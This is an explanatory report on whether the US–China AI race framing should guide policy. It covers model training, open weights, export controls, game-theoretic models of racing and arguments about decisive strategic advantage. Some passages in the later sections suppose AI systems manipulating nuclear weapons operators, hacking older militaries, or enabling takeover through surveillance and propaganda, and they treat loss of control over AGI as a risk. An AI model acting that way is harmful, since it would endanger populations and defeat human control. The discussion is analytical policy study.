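# The US–China AI race as a guide to policy, and the claim that authoritarian control will be built into the world's AI

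## The two AI industries and how American policy came to speak of a race

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since about 2017, American officials and executives have increasingly described the two industries as being in a race that the United States must win, and have judged regulation, public spending and trade rules by whether they help it win. This view, the race framing, has lasted through two changes of president. People who hold it often also worry that if Chinese AI spreads through the world, the censorship and surveillance that the Chinese Communist Party practises at home may spread with it.

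Both ideas depend on some technical facts, above all on who controls a model after its developer has finished it.

### Frontier models and the chips they need

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people use these models through chat applications like ChatGPT, but they can also write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. R1, which the Chinese startup DeepSeek released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters.

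Training sets the model's weights, which start as random numbers. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next would have scored higher. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, a great many facts and some ability to reason. In a second stage, developers train it on examples of good answers and reward responses that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as running a piece of code. During this stage the model learns to behave like an assistant, including which requests to refuse.

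All this takes a great deal of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that the first stage takes six operations per parameter in use for each token of text. R1 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only about 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. Training a model of that kind on ten trillion tokens would take 6 × 37 billion × 10 trillion operations, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴. One advanced AI chip, working at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 175 years, and two thousand wired together would take about a month. If all 671 billion parameters were active, training would take about eighteen times as many operations. The chips are needed again after training, since every answer the finished model gives requires more computation.

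Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. This gives the US government leverage through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to other countries.

### Hosted services and open weights

A developer can offer a model in two ways. With a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another. The provider receives every question and can filter the answers, change the model at any time or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese industry, point out that such models are not fully "open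 source", because developers seldom publish the training data and code as well.

The same model can reach people by both routes. A question typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to DeepSeek. If a hospital runs a downloaded copy on its own server, the question stays within the hospital. A cloud company can also host another company's open weights. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and customers of that service depend on Huawei. When people say a country is "using Chinese AI", they could mean any of these arrangements, which carry very different risks.

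Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. A bank might fine-tune a general model on its own documents. Singapore's national AI programme decided to build its main language model on Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The result is called a derivative model. How much of the original's character survives in it can only be settled by testing, and the question becomes important later in this report.

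Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this with R1, which writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The company used R1's worked solutions to train smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which then imitated R1's reasoning at a fraction of the running cost. DeepSeek started from existing models in Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's open-weight Llama family, so some of the results are American models further trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Because distillation needs only a model's answers, a competitor can also attempt it on a hosted service without access to the model's weights.

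### The developers, and why their habits differ

In late 2026 the leading American AI developers are OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta. In China the best known are DeepSeek and Alibaba, followed by the startups Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) and MiniMax. The large technology companies Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei also develop models. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, and these differ a good deal. DeepSeek came out of a private hedge fund, while Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from state bodies as well as from Alibaba and Tencent.

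Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning that their developers offer them only as hosted services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that cost them very large sums to train, and if they gave the weights away, any cloud company could sell the same product without having paid for the training. Keeping the weights also lets a developer watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model, which it couldn't do once thousands of people had downloaded the file. Some American developers have released open-weight models, including OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b, and many Chinese labs learned to build models by working with Meta's Llama.

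Chinese developers have had several reasons to release their models openly. Researchers at these labs see open release as a way to earn standing in the international AI community, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and a widely used free model can draw customers towards paid products. The second motive particularly suits Alibaba, which is China's largest cloud provider and can sell the computing its free models run on. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own. Open release also lets a company short of chips rely on other people's hardware, though this is more an inference from the firms' circumstances than a motive they have declared. Once a few good models were free, other developers came under pressure to release theirs. Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of the most vocal Chinese advocates of closed models.

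Licences loosened over the same period. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a licence that limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost anything.

The Chinese state has encouraged all this, but open release is not a government programme. Meinhardt and colleagues find that official support has mostly meant creating favourable conditions through public research money, a large pool of engineers and computing infrastructure. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state help before its success, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention. The policy may not last. Beijing cracked down hard on its technology companies from late 2020, and an accident or a security scare could lead it to restrict open models as well.

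### From the 2017 plan to the summits of 2026

American accounts of an AI race usually start with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017 (in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It planned for China to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips and core algorithms, among other things.

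Much of the plan concerns factories, hospitals, an ageing population and economic growth, but a wary American reader could find support in it for both of the worries described above. It speaks of seizing the strategic initiative, and it recommends using AI to detect shifts in the public mood early and so preserve social stability. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that American fear of losing began at this time. Soon afterwards, in a sponsored magazine piece, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Within a year, technology companies were also describing such a contest, often when they faced regulation.

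The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the idea close to official. The bipartisan, fifteen-member commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was unprepared and that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they already considered a peer in many areas. They proposed $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, pointing out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Elsewhere in the letter, they called the contest "a values competition" and cited China's use of AI for repression, at home and increasingly abroad. The competition they described covered talent, industry and military adoption, and had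 no single finishing line. They also wanted the United States to race together with partners on goals such as discovering vaccines.

The next year, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department limited Chinese access to advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and machinery for making advanced chips. Factories in China that made logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above set thresholds, now needed a licence for American equipment, and Chinese-owned factories could expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, justified the rules by citing China's use of such chips in weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. An official quoted in the document also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

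The bureau gave no hint of a race to build a decisive AI system. Transformer reports that fear of losing such a race was nonetheless part of the motive, and that this fear grew stronger after OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month. Members of the Biden administration became concerned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The article is openly hostile to the race framing, so its account of what officials privately believed deserves some caution, though the sequence of public events is not in dispute.

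DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The model's ability, and the modest computing power it seemed to need, startled investors, and Nvidia soon lost more market value in a single day than any company in American stock market history. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the same day R1 was released. His AI adviser, David Sacks, cited the model as proof that this was right, arguing that the order had held back American companies without regard to what China would do. Under Biden the race had been mainly an argument for keeping chips from China, but now it also became an argument for lighter regulation.

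On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*. The summary on the government's website, *America's AI Action Plan*, calls it a "roadmap to win the race" for global dominance by speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and leading in diplomacy and security. The fuller text in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. On this view, a country wins when others build on its technology, rather than when it invents AGI first. The plan therefore treats open-weight models as strategically valuable and calls for American ones "founded on American values". It also directs a government testing centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and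 Communist Party talking points. One of the commentators, Vivek Chilukuri, thought the language of dominance might put off allies who already worry about depending on American technology.

Rivalry and diplomacy have since continued side by side. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the target as remote use of advanced American chips. Three days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).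 By then the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

Schmidt and Work made two arguments in one letter, and each needs its own answer. The United States could stay ahead in capability while much of the world ran free Chinese models. It could also fall behind while users remained able to remove any censorship in those models. The first question is whether the race framing should drive American policy on AI, and the second is whether authoritarian control will spread with AI used around the world.

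## What it means to call AI development a race

Officials, executives and scholars who speak of an AI race rarely define the term. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, share no definition, though several describe a competition to reach some still undefined weapon that AGI would make possible. The editors mention another article that counts five races between the United States and China alone. The definition matters because the usual policy conclusion, that a country must hurry, follows from some meanings of the word but not others.

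### The parts of a race

A race in the strict sense has at least two parties, a shared finish line, and a prize that goes mainly to whoever gets there first. Each party also knows, or has good reason to believe, that the other is running. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen found the metaphor unsatisfactory for AI because it implies an end point, a winner and a loser, and perhaps even a decisive edge for the winner.

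The hardest part of the AI race to define is its finish line. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the common view in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a permanent advantage. But people disagree about what would count as AGI, and a system could surpass every mathematician and still manage a warehouse badly. According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

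The value of winning is also in doubt, because hurrying gains little if the runner-up can cheaply copy the winner a few months later. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian policy study, compares the situation to a rubber band because open models have repeatedly caught up with the leading ones within months, so other states can get capable AI without building frontier models themselves. The pattern may end if the leading companies find ways to protect their models from imitation.

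Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the case for racing assumes, among other things, that the rival is racing too. If China were not trying to build AGI quickly, the United States would have no urgent need to do so either. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that China's Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a separate track from general-purpose large models. That does not establish how hard Beijing is pursuing AGI.

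People often say "race" when they mean an arms race, ordinary economic competition or a contest over adoption. In an arms race, two states build up weapons in response to each other, and what one side considers defensive looks threatening to the other. The build-up can go on for decades because there is no finish line. Britain and Germany built battleships in this way before 1914. Ordinary economic competition has no finish line either, and a company that loses a sale usually stays in business. Its country may even gain, because its citizens can buy the rival's better or cheaper product. A contest over adoption depends on how widely and how well each country uses a technology, whoever invented it.

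### Several contests under one name

American policy documents treat at least four contests as one race. One is to be the first to build AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and it is the only one with anything like a finish line. The others are over military use, adoption throughout the economy, and whose technology and standards the rest of the world builds on. The White House's 2025 action plan emphasized the last of these most, while the fears that spread in Washington after ChatGPT were about AGI.

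A country can lead in one part of the AI race and trail in another. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, judged at the end of 2025 that American reasoning models were plainly better than Chinese ones, though not by years. He also observed that Chinese open-weight models had found customers abroad, including some American technology companies. So China was doing well at getting others to use its technology even though its reasoning models were weaker.

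The two countries can also be compared on how widely they adopt AI at home. China has large cloud computing companies, but the share of its businesses that use cloud services is half the American share, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter from about the end of May 2026. He also thinks the American military probably leads the world in using private firms' cloud technology. The gap in business cloud use is evidence against the common assumption that a centralised state must be quicker to adopt the technology it has, though cloud use is only a rough guide to AI use, and models can also be run without a hosted service. A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School described the rivalry as "multiple wars at once" and pointed out that a lead in language models does not automatically carry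 over to physical uses of AI, such as in factories and robots.

Asking who is ahead is therefore of little use without naming the contest. The choice of policy also depends on which contest is meant. Rushing out the next frontier model might help in the contest for AGI without helping a hospital that has no engineers to install it.

### Three games and what they imply about restraint

A contest can resemble a race without requiring both sides to run as fast as they can. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and people apply three of its simple games to AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that makes the three games easy to compare.

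In the model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect safety. Exactly one will develop AGI. That country gets a benefit A, and the other gets B from using that AGI. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as loss of control over AGI, its misuse to make weapons, or war between great powers.

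Abraham and colleagues use letters, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let A be 10, B be 2, x be one quarter and c be 1. If both countries hold back to the baseline pace, each can expect the average of 10 and 2, which is 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − 1 = 7, and leaves its rival with 3. If both accelerate, their chances are equal again but each bears the cost, so each can expect 5. Each cell in the tables gives the American payoff first.

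**Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1)**

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States does better by accelerating whether China holds back (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3). China's position is the same, so both accelerate and get 5, although both could have had 6 by holding back. A promise to hold back is worth little here because each side would gain by breaking it. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds the added danger, c. Here the gain is ¼ × 8 = 2, and the danger is 1.

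Now raise c to 3 and leave everything else as it was.

**Stag hunt (c = 3)**

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Accelerating is still the best answer to a rival that accelerates (a payoff of 3 against 1), but holding back has become the best answer to a rival that holds back (6 against 5). This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a small animal alone. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game". The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In one both accelerate, and in the other, which both prefer, both hold back. The only reason to accelerate is fear that the other side will, so restraint can last if each side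 is confident that the other will hold back.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards disaster and the first to swerve loses. Abraham and colleagues consider this game unrealistic for AGI. In their model, the full harm falls on both countries as soon as either one accelerates, so a country gains no safety by holding back once its rival has sped up. They acknowledge, though, that two countries rushing might be more dangerous than one. If the harm is 1 when one country accelerates and 5 when both do, and the other numbers stay the same, the game becomes chicken.

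**Chicken (cost 1 if one accelerates, 5 if both do)**

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 1, 1 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Each country would still like to accelerate alone, but it would rather yield than have both accelerate (3 against 1). The stable outcomes are those in which one country races and the other yields. Each therefore has a motive to look as if it will never yield, perhaps by making public commitments that are hard to withdraw. If both do this convincingly, they end up with the worst result in the table.

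Someone who thinks AI is a prisoner's dilemma has to believe that coming first is worth much more than coming second, that haste greatly improves the odds of coming first, and that the added danger is small by comparison. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes another way the same game can arise. If each government values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, it loses by pausing while the other continues. Both countries may race even when each expects a net loss. If 6 is subtracted from every figure in the first table, both still accelerate, and each ends up with −1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a more elaborate model of this situation, which it calls the "suicide region".

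In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a philosophy teacher calculated how much danger would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. In this version, holding back means not building superintelligence at all. W is the value of winning, D is the harm of a catastrophe, and q is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes the catastrophe. If the rival is not building, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and not building is worth zero. The game becomes a stag hunt once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

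That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to China, because if neither country races, neither can lose. The harm of losing does matter in the RAND model, through A − B, because in that model someone develops AGI even when both countries hold back. People who disagree about which game the two governments are playing may therefore have different kinds of restraint in mind, either developing AGI more slowly and carefully or not building superintelligence at all.

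Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries invest round after round, earning something from ordinary AI along the way, until AGI arrives by chance in one of the rounds. Suppose the figures in the first table still apply when it arrives. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as holding back together earns each country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is one in two, the advantage must be 1 per round. The sooner AGI seems likely to arrive, the less the ordinary returns count and the stronger the temptation to accelerate. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, began with a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage and found that repeated play made the instability worse. Cooperation became possible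 only after Root added catastrophic risks that build up over time.

All these tables assume that the two countries are equally strong and see the same dangers. If Washington rates the harm at 1 and Beijing rates it at 3, the United States accelerates whatever China does, and China's best response is to accelerate too. Both therefore race if one government thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the other sees a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of equal strength. In its model, a country that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly even, both race unless they consider catastrophe extremely harmful. When one is well ahead, it can sometimes reasonably pause, while the other keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. A pause also makes sense in more cases when winning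 brings less of an advantage, or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, think the stag hunt is the right game. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), they define a race as a contest for something that only one party can enjoy and that neither can keep the other from seeking, as in the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*. AI models don't meet both conditions. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, and has, while one person's use of a downloaded DeepSeek model leaves just as much for everyone else. Babic and Wong conclude that both countries would gain most by cooperating to trade AI products and prevent mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the other.

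Their point about models as products is sound, and it is a reason not to treat every Chinese commercial success as an American loss. It is less helpful on the security question. Models can be copied and shared without limit, but two rivals can't both have military superiority. Whether the gains from cooperation outweigh the temptation to seek that superiority depends on how large the prize and the danger are, and knowing whether a good can be shared doesn't settle either.

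Perhaps no single game fits all the contests. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. It treats standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which everyone wants a common standard but each may prefer its own. On that view, the United States and China could compete to build the next frontier model and still have good reason to agree on how to test it.

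The choice of words can also influence which outcome governments reach. In a stag hunt, a government that expects its rival to race should race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on an anthology from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge, in which British experts warned that talk of an arms race could become self-fulfilling for this sort of reason. In the same anthology, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the 2025 Paris AI summit, reject the race framing altogether and want policy to focus on public benefit.

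### The bomb, the moon and electricity

The development of the atomic bomb came close to a true race by this definition. The United States began its wartime project largely because it feared Germany would build a bomb first, the finish line was a working weapon, and the prize was enormous. Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute argues that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. But the German army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942, and American work continued at full speed even after Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near having one.

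The advantage of getting the bomb first also shrank with time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and the two countries then built up warheads for decades in an arms race with no finish line. Coming second, third or fourth seems to have mattered much less during the Cold War than it would have during the Second World War. Roggeveen therefore argues that how much it matters to be first in AI depends on whether AI will be a more important weapon than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a longer contest for advantage.

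The race to the moon fits the definition best, though its prize had only modest strategic value. After Yuri Gagarin made the first human spaceflight in April 1961, John F. Kennedy asked advisers for a space programme with dramatic results that the United States could win. He settled on landing a man on the moon before the decade was out. The Soviet Union had the same goal, though it kept its landing programme secret and later denied having been in a race. The Americans landed in July 1969, while the Soviet Union's giant N1 rocket failed on all four of its flights. The United States took nearly all the prestige by arriving first, but the landing gave it no lasting power over its rival, and Americans stopped going to the moon in 1972.

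Electricity fails the test at almost every point. Several countries developed it at once, nobody can name the day one of them won, and the benefits went to those that rewired their factories, homes and railways over the following decades. Yet it was among the technologies that most changed which countries were powerful, and Jeffrey Ding thinks AI will follow the same path.

### Ding's argument, and whether self-improving AI breaks the pattern

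Ding set out this view in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whereas the usual theory holds that it rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Spreading one raises productivity everywhere but takes decades, and it depends less on star scientists than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular mill, bank or hospital.

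*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers the historical cases. Britain pulled ahead during the first industrial revolution by spreading machinery across many trades, helped by institutes that gave mechanics evening lectures. Germany later had the more celebrated chemists, but the United States gained more from using machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes in many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. Ding thinks the United States is well placed to win the same kind of contest in AI. He would have Washington train more engineers and keep American universities open to Chinese students rather than concentrate on stopping inventions from leaking to China.

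The reviewers mostly accept the history but question what it implies. David Kang suggests that Japan, with about half the American population, was never likely to catch up with the United States, whereas China needs only a quarter of American income per head to match the size of its economy. Ding answers that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer than China has, with an economy that peaked at 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s, against about 65 per cent for China in 2025. Daniel Drezner raises a more awkward objection for policy, which is that people can identify a general-purpose technology with confidence only in hindsight, and few politicians plan for gains that take a generation to arrive.

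Neither point addresses the main reason for thinking that AI might be an exception, which is that AI, unlike electricity, already does part of the research needed to improve it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how believers in an AI race expect this to develop. Once AI systems can do most of the research, they expect progress to depend on the quality of the systems a country already has. The leader's better systems would then make better successors faster, so any gap would keep growing, and even a small lead could become impossible to close. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers, likewise ask whether AI is a special case because its self-replication could drive its spread.

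Ding took up this possibility in ChinAI. His evidence is an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around the AI, designing the environment it worked in and setting up ways to check its output, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Ding reasons that if a team of three at a leading AI company needed such adjustments, a whole economy or army will need years. One reader who admired his book replied that Ding was still not taking seriously the chance of massive improvement within a short time. The reader has a point, because the experiment shows the difficulties of working with the models available at the time, and better models may do more of the checking and reorganising themselves.

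The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Ding's theory explains which country becomes richer and more productive, which requires a technology to reach thousands of workplaces. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals lastingly, might require only a few uses of a technology, such as disabling an enemy's command systems. The atomic bomb mattered without spreading through the American economy. Ding replies that electricity also changed armies slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. That is good evidence about technologies that people had to improve and install themselves, but weaker evidence about one that could take over much of that work.

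## The argument that the United States must reach advanced AI first

The most serious case for racing China starts from the possibility that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a lasting one. It has four premises:

1. Whoever first builds AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Control of such AI by the Chinese Communist Party would be far worse than American control.
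3. China could get there first.
4. Policy built on the race framing makes an American win likelier, at a tolerable cost.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent. Advocates can fairly reply that 41 per cent is enough to act on when the stakes are this high.

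This section tests premises 1 and 2. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke dispute premise 3 in The Wire China, arguing that Beijing has not made AGI a national target. Later sections examine whether it has, along with the downsides of racing.

### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the call for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States and its democratic allies to hold a lead of perhaps two years over China, protect the AI companies against spies and build the largest computing clusters in America. He argued that a two-year lead would leave time to stop for six months and make sure the systems could be controlled, which a two-month lead would not. Once the Chinese government saw that it had lost,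 Washington would offer not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that many Americans already believed a race was under way.

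In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente". In Transformer's summary, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian governments could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or stay as they were and face a superior military. Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, would leave the Communist Party in charge of China.

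The fullest recent defence of this argument is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026. Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. It still thinks that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would be enormously valuable.

By September Amodei was worried enough about the speed of progress to call for slowing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asks AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and asks their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He still wants the democracies to stay ahead, and Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that he would let them slow down only by as much as they lead. Elliot Leavy objected even to this limited slowdown in an UnHerd article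 that month, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

These advocates have money at stake. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Aschenbrenner later founded a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, as Transformer reports. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

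The process would start inside the AI companies, with AI speeding up the research that improves it. In 2024 this was largely a forecast. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In his September essay, he described progress since about the summer as "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

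Next, the gap between the leader and its rival has to widen. Suppose two countries each improve their AI by one unit a year, and one is six months, or half a unit, ahead. When the leader's AI becomes good enough to do most of the research, the leader's progress jumps to ten units a year. When the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader is five units ahead, which is five years of progress at the old rate. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds to a similar jump in the pace of technological progress generally within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

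But the rival now speeds up too, and from then on it passes every milestone exactly six months after the leader. That is the same delay as before, even though the gap in capability is ten times as large. If progress slows near some physical limit, the rival will catch up.

A country that is ahead in AI needs some further advantage to lengthen its lead in time. Anthropic thinks that chips can provide it, because a company with more of them can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It cites an estimate that, under tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing capacity as China's AI sector. A leader without such an advantage would have to turn its better AI into power within the six months.

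Aschenbrenner expects this power to be military first. If billions of automated scientists worked on weapons, he argues, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If a decade brought a century of progress, a two- or three-year lead would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but a six-month lead would equal only five. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of months could still be enough if AI improves even faster, since the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down older militaries by hacking them.

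The economic route is slower. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year once robots can build robot factories. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year becomes nearly 14 times as large in a decade, and it could overwhelm a rival with the number of its drones and missile interceptors, even if they were not much better than the rival's.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had spent many years building its equipment and training people to use it.

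### Nuclear weapons, theft and the time it takes to build an army

China has nuclear weapons, so an advantage over it would be decisive only if it neutralised them. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei adds that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He suggests that a country might even take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever giving them a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. He is less confident than Aschenbrenner and admits that deterrence may hold, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on it.

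The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The arithmetic supports him, because a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly. If a country has ten missile submarines and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all ten only 60 per cent of the time. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, the attacker fails about one time in ten, and one surviving submarine can destroy several cities. The defender can also add decoys and launchers, or decide to fire as soon as it detects an attack.

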